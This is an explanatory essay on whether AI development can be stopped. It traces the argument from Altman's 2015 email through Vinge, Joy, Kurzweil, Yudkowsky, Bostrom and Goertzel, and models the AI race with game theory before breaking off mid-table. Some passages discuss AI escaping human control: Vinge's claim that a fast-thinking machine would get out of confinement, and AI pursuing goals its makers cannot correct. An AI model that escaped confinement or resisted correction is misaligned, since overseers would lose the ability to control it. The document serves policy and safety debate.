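# Whether AI development can be stopped, and what the answer implies for who builds it

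## The argument and its parts

The argument is that nobody can stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI), so people who fear it should build it themselves. Sam Altman made this argument in three sentences of an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

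The rest of the email outlines a plan in which Y Combinator might start a Manhattan Project for AI (the original was the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb). A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the project would obey and support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. By December, the two of them and several researchers had founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

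Others reasoned this way before Altman, and some still do. Dario Amodei, who read drafts of Altman's blog posts on machine intelligence in 2015, now heads Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and describes founding Anthropic as a way to lower risk across the industry by building carefully.

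Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. So somebody will build advanced AI.
3. How that turns out depends on who builds it and how they go about it.
4. So people who care how it turns out should build it themselves, or influence those who do.

Step 1, the infeasibility premise, is that in practice nobody can stop AI development or delay it indefinitely. Altman gives no reasons for it in his email. Step 2 also requires that advanced AI is possible and that somebody with the means wants it. In 2015 it was still worth arguing about whether advanced AI was possible. Altman complained in *Machine intelligence, part 2* of people who were almost proud of their certainty that silicon would never replicate the algorithms in their neurons. Anyone who now calls for a stop already assumes that it is possible.

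Step 3 combines two claims, that it matters who builds AI and that it matters how they build it. Altman's email makes the first claim, since he wanted someone other than Google to build it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason to care about this when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that whichever company first develops artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks) would have a very big and growing lead, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). OpenAI's founders did not want any single owner to have that lead, including themselves. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 message in which Altman proposes to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, and one from the next year in which Musk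 writes that no one company or person should control it. Amodei puts more weight on how AI is built. He argues that whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in and how they test them, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

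A reader might accept every earlier step and still reject the move to step 4. That move requires that someone who enters the field can expect to do better than the people they outcompete, and that they don't make everyone else go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careless builders can make the risks much worse. But he reads Anthropic as racing towards more powerful AI so that it can also lead on safety, which draws other companies into both races. This is a poor trade if even the leader's safety is far from adequate. Musk made a similar point about his own part in July 2026, when he said that backing OpenAI as a counterweight to Google may have done the opposite of what he intended, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He has also founded another AI company,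 xAI, and the judge in his lawsuit remarked to the lawyers that he was working in the field whose risks he described.

### What people want to stop, and the words for it

People want to stop AI development largely because they fear losing control of it. Developers might build a system that pursues goals they never intended and that they can no longer correct. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* dwelt on the danger of software improving itself so fast that its makers lose control of events. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also names misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Another fear is that whoever controls a vastly superior AI might use it to rule everyone else. For this reason, two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk in 2017 that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that the control he was asking for would let him become the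 dictator.

Most demands for a stop are addressed to frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable AI models of their time. Some concern only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many of these demands rely on compute, the amount of computation needed to train or run a model. Sutskever explained why compute matters in a 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk. An academic laboratory could once compete with Google, he wrote, because a large cluster of machines let Google run more experiments but not larger ones. Then engineers learnt to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, and the smallest cluster that could keep up became 10 to 100 times larger.

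A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI, with no fixed end date. A pause is a stop with a stated length or a stated condition for resuming. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up; Amodei says it does not mean halting model training. Because pacing is not a stop, Altman could write in 2015 that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and still agree in September 2026 that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

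People who want a halt do not regard pacing as a milder version of one. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei proposes slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei put numbers on his proposal, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether there is a danger that slowing down would not help anyone see, and Amodei thinks slowing down does help. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. The two men disagree about what would be worth doing, which does not settle what anyone could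 do.

### Who stops, what stops, and for how long

"Nobody can stop AI" sounds like one claim. It is a whole family of them, because it leaves open who would have to stop, what they would have to stop doing, and for how long. The proposals of autumn 2026 show how far apart the members of the family lie. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported the measures that Anthropic took on its own, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* the law that Amodei wants, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar:

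| Measure | Who stops | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay | One firm | Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | One firm | Using a new frontier model to research more capable ones | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | All frontier developers under US law | The same use, for much more capable models | 60 to 90 days, with possible extension |
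| Sanders–Casar bill | Everyone under US law | Superintelligence | For ever |

Anthropic can evidently stop part of its work for some weeks, since it has said it is doing so, but AI development has continued elsewhere. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan and second-hand account, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Those models came out of earlier training, so the releases are weak evidence of what Google trained during Anthropic's pause. Amodei's estimate in the same account is stronger evidence. He puts American frontier developers rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, others would soon overtake a firm that stopped for good. A firm can therefore stop its own development but probably can't stop AI development as a whole. This doesn't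 settle whether the United States and China could stop it together.

The scope of a ban matters as much. A ban on all AI research would have to reach every student with an ordinary computer, and it is hard to see who could enforce it. Large training runs would be easier to stop because they need clusters of specialised machines. In 2017 Sutskever already put the hardware for AGI at up to $10 billion. Altman wrote in 2015 that a lone inventor might build AGI first but a well-funded group was more likely to, and that large companies and their investors do not want to break major laws. So it may be possible to stop the largest training runs even if nobody can stop AI research. Musk has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported.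 That would help against misuse, but much less against a model that escapes control inside the company that trained it.

A ban that holds for a year may also fail over twenty. Sutskever expected hardware for AI to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Even at a fraction of that rate, many more firms would soon be able to afford training runs that only a handful could afford when the ban began, and inspectors would have more places to watch.

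These distinctions make Altman's two positions of 2015 easier to reconcile. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported that in the first week of March he called on the American government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He wanted regulators to look for groups that were training such systems, periodically check what companies' systems could do, and require safeguards such as human approval for each round of self-improvement. He thought most companies would comply, and that the United States would not lose its lead over a little regulation. Less than three months later, he told Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was all but impossible. Both positions can be right if governments can restrain the large firms in their own countries for a time but nobody can restrain everyone forever.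 In that case, the email rules out only the most demanding kind of stop, one that is both universal and permanent.

Amodei calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The second and third are reasons not to want a stop. Only the first bears on feasibility, and it is an argument against a stop by the democracies alone, not against one that China also kept. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he does not think it is impossible for a firm to stop.

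In practice, "cannot" often means "will not, unless the others do". Altman told employees in September 2026 that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Devor in *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the same difficulty among governments. It reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for pacing, while President Trump rejected it and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold China back. Refusals like these are strong evidence of what governments wanted that autumn, but weaker evidence of what they could do if they came to want something else.

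### The difference from technological determinism

The infeasibility premise holds that enough people, with enough money and power, will choose to continue developing AI, and that nobody can make them all choose otherwise. People on both sides confuse this claim about people's choices with technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course whatever people choose. A treaty that the major powers signed and kept would refute the premise, whereas a strict determinist must hold that such a treaty is impossible. A strict determinist must also reject step 3, because the character of the builder would make no difference if technology followed its own course.

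Amodei rejects the idea that the outcome of AI development is predetermined. He writes that some people imagine building AI as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, whereas he thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. His language is not always so careful. Quartz quotes a January 2026 essay in which he writes that humanity is "about to be handed" almost unimaginable power. This wording omits that the companies training the models, including his own, are the ones handing it over.

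Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop towards whatever makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money by rewarding some uses and punishing others. This is enough to answer the determinist, but someone who holds the infeasibility premise can agree with all of it and still doubt that any regulator, or any group of them, can change the rewards everywhere at once.

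## Early statements that AI could not be stopped, 1993 to 2014

The claim that AI development cannot be stopped was in print more than twenty years before Altman's email. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made it in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Vinge expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than people within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because such minds would speed up progress so much that people would have to discard their existing ideas about the future.

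Vinge accepted that technical obstacles might prevent superhuman AI from ever being built. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against machine minds, and they might be right. A single neuron might also do so much computing that the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. But he wrote that even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it, the work would continue, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

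On Vinge's account, governments could end up building a superhuman mind without ever deciding to, because each would repeatedly refuse to give up a slightly better machine while its rivals got one. This is a good explanation of why a single government would not stop alone, but a weaker one of why governments that were all terrified would not agree to stop together, since each would gain from the others' restraint. Vinge did not discuss treaties or say who the "someone else" would be once every government had forbidden the work.

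Vinge used the same reasoning against safety measures. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom), had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use what they produced. Vinge answered that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would find a way out. He also argued that building rules into the machine would not help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines. If he was right, competition threatens both a ban and the plan to build AI carefully on the grounds that somebody will build it anyway. The second plan works only if a careful builder can take precautions and still keep up with competitors.

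Vinge nevertheless thought that people had some influence, because they would start the process. He compared it to an avalanche set off by a small push, which people could choose, though they might not know which push was right. He suggested putting more effort into amplifying human intelligence through networks and better interfaces, so that people could take part in what followed. He had hoped to find this clearly safer, but was sure only that it deserved consideration, since enhancing individuals might create a "rather sinister elite".

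### Broad and narrow relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in a long essay for Wired (2000) that people could stop developing AI. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because their products might copy themselves and knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction. He considered two ways of living with the danger. Spreading into space would leave most of humanity behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Building defensive shields, he thought, would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, or deliberately giving up the development of a technology. He accepted that this would mean limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

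Joy's evidence that a technology could be given up came from weapons. The United States had stopped developing biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, it realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country was safer without them. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy thought the physicists who built the atomic bomb had done worse. They began because Hitler might get one first, and they continued after Germany surrendered. He attributed this mainly to momentum, which is a reason to decide early but doesn't prove that nobody could have decided otherwise.

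Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Inspectors could tell military from civilian nuclear work reasonably well, and could detect tests by their radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be mostly commercial, so it would be hard to verify that people had given them up, because the work would look like legitimate business. He thought this problem could be solved with inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and engineers willing to blow the whistle. He also conceded that ideas, unlike plutonium, need no mining and that anyone can copy them. His plan therefore required people to give up a technology before the knowledge behind it spread, and he believed the last chance to do so was approaching fast.

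The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had helped to alert Joy to these dangers, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He wrote that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. He and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology anyone could or should give up. Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to give up all of it. Kurzweil thought it almost as hopeless to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because countless miniaturisation projects with different aims were leading there anyway. He quoted with approval Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a single system and that nobody can keep the good parts without the bad.

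Kurzweil also argued that broad relinquishment would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations, and that it would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. The first argument, like Vinge's, is much stronger against a country that stops alone than against a ban that every country keeps. The second applies to a universal ban too, but Kurzweil had just explained that profit was a main motive for this research, and he did not say how much research would continue once nobody could legally sell the results.

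Kurzweil did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment, but his examples all came from nanotechnology. Engineers could agree never to build devices that replicate in the natural environment. They could also make any replicator fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not multiply on its own. A manufacturer loses little by obeying rules like these. Kurzweil gave no equivalent for AI, and it is hard to think of one, since the great general ability that people fear in AI is also what customers would pay for.

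### Who "we" are

Joy wrote throughout about what "we" must give up, but Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that any such "we" existed. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded to develop "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is mostly about how to design such a system. Near the end, he gives regulation and relinquishment a minus and gives a plus to "selective support", which means picking the technology one likes and speeding it up.

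He begins his case against relinquishment with what a ban would have to achieve. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food succeed if they keep the technology from becoming common, but opponents of AI and nanotechnology, which he calls catalytic, succeed only if nobody ever develops them. He does not define "catalytic" in that passage, but he evidently means that a single instance could change everything else.

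Yudkowsky then argues that humanity is not united enough to make such a decision. If it could decide not to develop AI, it could much more easily decide to end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy. The most he can imagine is an official ban on AI in the United States and most other countries. Meanwhile, he expects computing to keep getting cheaper in line with Moore's law, the trend by which a chip's computing power doubles every couple of years. As machines improved, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually it might emerge by accident.

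Preventing this would require halting the progress of computers as well. Yudkowsky challenged anyone who claimed they could do that to first get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

This is a severe test because states that own nuclear weapons would have to destroy something they believe protects them, whereas a ban on AI in 2001 would only have required them not to build something that nobody had. In another way the test is too easy, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because computers, unlike warheads, are useful to civilians. But he offered it as a test of whether anyone could turn the world away from computing, so it gives less reason to think that governments could not restrain the largest AI projects while ordinary computers went on improving.

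It would also take time for AI to pass from governments to a hacker in a basement. By Yudkowsky's own account, a ban would delay the technology by a few years and leave its development to a state or faction that ignored the ban. He therefore has to show that the delay is not worth its drawbacks. He argues that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because researchers can make up for a lack of insight with brute force, but does not obviously help them make AI Friendly, which takes understanding. As computers improve, less capable people can build AI, while making it safe stays as hard as before. He concludes that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers first become powerful enough.

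That conclusion follows only if safety research makes little progress while a ban delays AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky, who has since come to support a ban, thought that one would cripple academic discussion of Friendly AI and hide projects from public view. He also thought that even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban would spread the idea that AI is evil and make his institute's work harder.

He attributed the popularity of relinquishment to people's tendency to run the other way when told about a threat, even when a slight change of course would be safer, because doing something relieves the tension. This may be true of some people, but it does not bear on whether a ban would work.

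### Whether governments could regulate what they could not stop

Yudkowsky needed separate reasons to reject regulation, because regulation could work by making AI's builders careful, without stopping AI development. He relied instead on a kind of natural selection, in which the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle safety well. He thought a review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and that even then it might do more harm than good by imposing its ideas on all the others.

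He also expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. Almost every proposal he had heard was for some supposedly unbreakable feature, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. He thought people found such rules attractive because they imagined an AI as a resentful human who needed restraining. He thought enshrining even his own theory in law would bring politics into a subject he expected to go on improving.

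Yudkowsky's best argument is that an inspector can check whether a design has a certain feature, but not whether the programmers understood why it was there or were honest with themselves while they worked. He compared this to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code built from separate, self-contained parts). Someone who doesn't grasp the idea will write code that looks modular but isn't. He did not believe that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and also let a court verify that it had been obeyed. This is a strong objection to laws about how a mind should work, but a much weaker one to a law that limits the size of the machines people may use, because an inspector can count processors without understanding what runs on them.

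Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He wrote that the people who then had power and money would see that superhuman AI threatened their position and would try to use it to protect themselves. The brightest researchers might well have the breakthrough ideas, but they would not choose the values of the finished machines. Wealthy organisations would get the ideas by reading them, hiring the researchers or buying the work. Governments might seize the work, as he said they had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. A corporation would then build an AI that valued profit, and a government would build one that valued political and military power.

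Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could prevent this, by getting governments to regulate AI as they regulate cars, household chemicals and pollution. He wanted an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. He also accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and compared arguing with it to arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Hibbard did not claim that anyone could stop AI, but he disagreed about what to do next. He had the stronger argument about motives, because Yudkowsky's selection process favours clever researchers but does nothing to make their employers benevolent. Hibbard had less to say about verification. He complained that the Institute had no rigorous standard for words like "good" and "valid", but a regulator would need such standards too. The Institute asked him for a draft of an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one.

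### Changing the order, or buying time

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But he had in mind a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories.

He thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrived and in what order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean developing vaccines faster and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Such a policy can succeed to varying degrees, and it can work without stopping a dangerous technology altogether. It works if, for example,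 the technology arrives five years later than it otherwise would have and a defence against it arrives first.

Bostrom stated the premise more exactly in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. Readers who quote it in support of inevitability tend to omit the condition. The conjecture leaves open the possibility that development ceases, and it includes no timeline.

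Bostrom raised the conjecture to answer scientists who say that cutting their funding is futile because somebody else will do the research. He noted that hardly anyone calls it futile to increase a field's funding, though the argument should apply equally there. He also denied that the conjecture makes control pointless. Development might cease, for example through an existential catastrophe. Even if it doesn't, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances.

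The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to buy time by a stranger route. Realistically, Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wrote, nobody can stop technology from developing. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, then China and Russia would probably see an opportunity and not an example to follow. He did not believe in Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment either, because regulators are slow and because it takes less and less money and education to do great harm. His solution was to build a machine somewhat more intelligent than people and have it hold back everything more dangerous. He gave five premises:

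1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor the development of technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI nanny is much easier to build than a superhuman AI that would reliably bring about a good future.
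5. It is undesirable to restrain new technologies permanently or for a very long time.

The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that could interfere with its work and helping to abolish disease and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew of it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a limit Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. He developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, which begins with the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that if superhuman AI does not appear in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people, or human-level AIs, lose the motivation to create it. Goertzel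 offered the nanny as one way this might happen, and in this paper he allowed for a version that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

Goertzel held that nobody could halt technology, but he also proposed a way to halt a large part of it. These claims are consistent if "nobody" means no existing human institution. But he conceded that somebody would have to install the AI nanny. Either one party would act without the others' agreement, or the great powers would cooperate much more closely than they did in 2011, which he thought would become easier once their leaders understood the risks. Governments that could agree to put one machine in charge of the world's surveillance could presumably also agree to a treaty. His best reply is the third premise, that human inspectors could not keep up. The nanny would then replace the inspectors, but diplomats would still have to negotiate the agreement.

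Another difficulty is that the nanny is itself a mildly superhuman AI. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making it safe would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. If they were right, the fourth premise fails, and people would have to solve those problems before the nanny could give them more time to work on them.

### How two reviewers ranked the options

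In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) reviewed and sorted the proposals in the literature and gave their own opinion of each approach. Some proposals would constrain an AGI from outside, for instance by confining it, and others would build the constraints into its design. The rest were responses by society, such as ignoring the risk, adapting laws and institutions to AGI, regulating research, enhancing people to keep up with AGI, or relinquishing AGI altogether.

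Sotala and Yampolskiy included regulation, but not relinquishment, in their list of the most promising proposals. They expected regulation to be difficult. It would have to be global, since a single country that refused to take part might cause a catastrophe, but governments had struggled to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change. A country that limited its research might even encourage others to speed up. Lobbyists would distort the laws, and researchers who thought the concern overblown might follow only the letter of the rules. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) suggested that governments might not act until a spectacular achievement, an "AGI Sputnik", made the prospect of AGI obvious. Human-level AI might then arrive before anyone had finished negotiating a treaty.

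Sotala and Yampolskiy noted, however, that international regulation has worked for many technologies, and they thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. On balance they supported regulation, though they did not claim to know which form would work best. They thought relinquishment had the same problems as regulation to a greater degree, and they knew of no general-purpose technology like AGI that people had permanently given up.

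This ranking is the judgement of two authors, one of whom had himself proposed review boards for AGI research. It is still notable because the paper lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an affiliation. Thirteen years earlier, when the institute had a different name, Yudkowsky had put a minus sign beside regulation on its behalf.

They were less enthusiastic about differential technological development, because it is often unclear which technologies to slow. Better communication networks might give a hostile AI more machines to take over, or they might be harder to attack. Some people thought AGI research would be dangerous until philosophers and engineers had worked out how to make it safe. Others wanted to invest in it immediately, while computers were still weak and progress would be gradual.

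### Hardware, secrecy and small teams

Much of this disagreement is about how powerful a computer AI would need. Vinge thought self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. At a workshop he described, most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Joy thought that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Yudkowsky went furthest, expecting the computing power required to fall until any good hacker might be able to build an AI.

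Hibbard, by contrast, wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on the $5 billion computers of wealthy organisations and not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He was also most worried about a different danger, AIs that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which takes a great deal of computing however clever the programmer is. If he was right about the hardware, a hacker in a basement may one day be able to build a powerful AI, but only long after a large company has built the same thing.

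Yudkowsky's view of small teams follows from his view of the hardware. In his account, the intelligence needed to create AI slowly falls, so the cleverest of the competing teams succeeds first. He allowed that money might matter more than cleverness. In that case, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness.

Whether AI research can be kept secret also depends on the hardware it needs. Kurzweil's fear that banned research would continue underground is reasonable if the work fits into an ordinary laboratory. Several writers covered in Sotala and Yampolskiy's review thought AGI much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, because it needs less infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, noting that frontier research tends to require major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect.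 Bostrom had made a similar exception in 2002 for technologies that need large factories.

These assumptions largely depend on one another. A small team could not run a project that needs a $5 billion computer, and such a project would be hard to hide, so a ban that the main powers agreed on could last much longer than Yudkowsky expected. But they would still have to agree, and expensive hardware does not weaken Vinge's argument about competitive advantage.

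## Economic and military incentives to keep going

Vinge thought that governments would build superhuman AI even if they were terrified of it, because each would expect its rivals to benefit if it held back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps to work out when he would be right. The answer depends largely on how dangerous the rivals think AI is and whether they trust each other.

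### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers can each race or hold back. The prize is worth 100. A developer that races alone takes all of it, and if both race or both hold back, they get 50 each. Any racing, by one or by both, brings a disaster with probability p. A disaster destroys the prize and leaves each developer 400 worse off than at the start, even one that held back. On average, a developer can then expect:

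| | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 50 | −400p |
| It races | 100 − 500p | 50 − 450p |

If a rival is racing, a developer's average payoff is 50(1 − p) higher if it races too, where p is the probability of disaster. Racing is therefore better unless disaster is certain. The rival already exposes everyone to the disaster, so a developer that holds back gives up its share of the prize without becoming any safer. Someone can therefore sincerely fear AI and still build it. If p is 20%, for example, the developer loses an average of 40 by racing and 80 by holding back.

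Racing against a rival that holds back is better than holding back too only if 100 − 500p is more than 50, which means p must be below 10%. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does best to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Above 10% it becomes an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it does not. Two developers who both put the risk at 20% could both hold back indefinitely, or both race and do themselves great harm. In either case, neither could do better by changing course alone.

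The two developers don't need to trust each other completely. Each should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above (1 − p)/(9p). That threshold is about 81% when p is 12%, 44% when p is 20%, and 26% when p is 30%, so the more dangerous they think AI is, the less they need to trust each other.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, analyzes a similar game in which nobody gains anything if both sides hold back. The threshold is then 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a developer deciding whether to break a pause that its rival is keeping is in no danger of losing. People who argue that the United States must keep going usually talk about how terrible losing would be. That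 fear does affect how sure each side must be that the other will hold back. If losing had a payoff of −100 in the game above, a developer that put p at 20% would have to be about 62% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 44%.

The result also depends on assumptions that a reader might reject. One is that developers who hold back still get the prize eventually by building AI slowly and safely. If holding back meant that nobody ever got it, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%. Another is that the developers choose once and at the same moment, so neither can respond to what the other does.

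A fearful developer's case for racing depends most on the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racer instead separately risks a disaster with probability p, a developer that holds back makes everyone safer, and once p is above about 11%, holding back is better even against a rival that races. The LessWrong essayist made the same point to a reader. Assuming that a second racer adds no danger is reasonable if the first superintelligence would prevent any other from appearing, but not if several companies could each cause a catastrophe.

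The developers may also disagree about p. If one puts it at 5% and the other at 20%, the first expects 75 from racing alone, against 50 from holding back, so it will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, will race too. Both will therefore race if one is unworried, or if a worried developer wrongly believes its rival is unworried. The LessWrong essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero", so they could easily be on opposite sides of the threshold.

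In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) avoid this difficulty by assuming that both countries perceive the same risks and benefits. They still conclude that countries will have reason to accelerate until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. This is a demanding condition, because each side must know the risks, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on.

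### How carefully to race

Developers also choose how many precautions to take while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a contest between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

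A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong et al. thought AI researchers were close to this position at the time, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But if it wins, which has probability 1/n, its AI is more dangerous by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

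More teams make the race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win and so has less reason to care about the safety of an AI it will probably never build. Enmity between teams also adds to the danger, because it makes losing worse. The danger falls when skill matters more to who wins, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. The winner therefore takes almost no precautions when the top two teams are almost level, and they are more likely to be almost level when more teams compete.

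In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams gamble. For teams with the greatest enmity (e = 1) and a μ of 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
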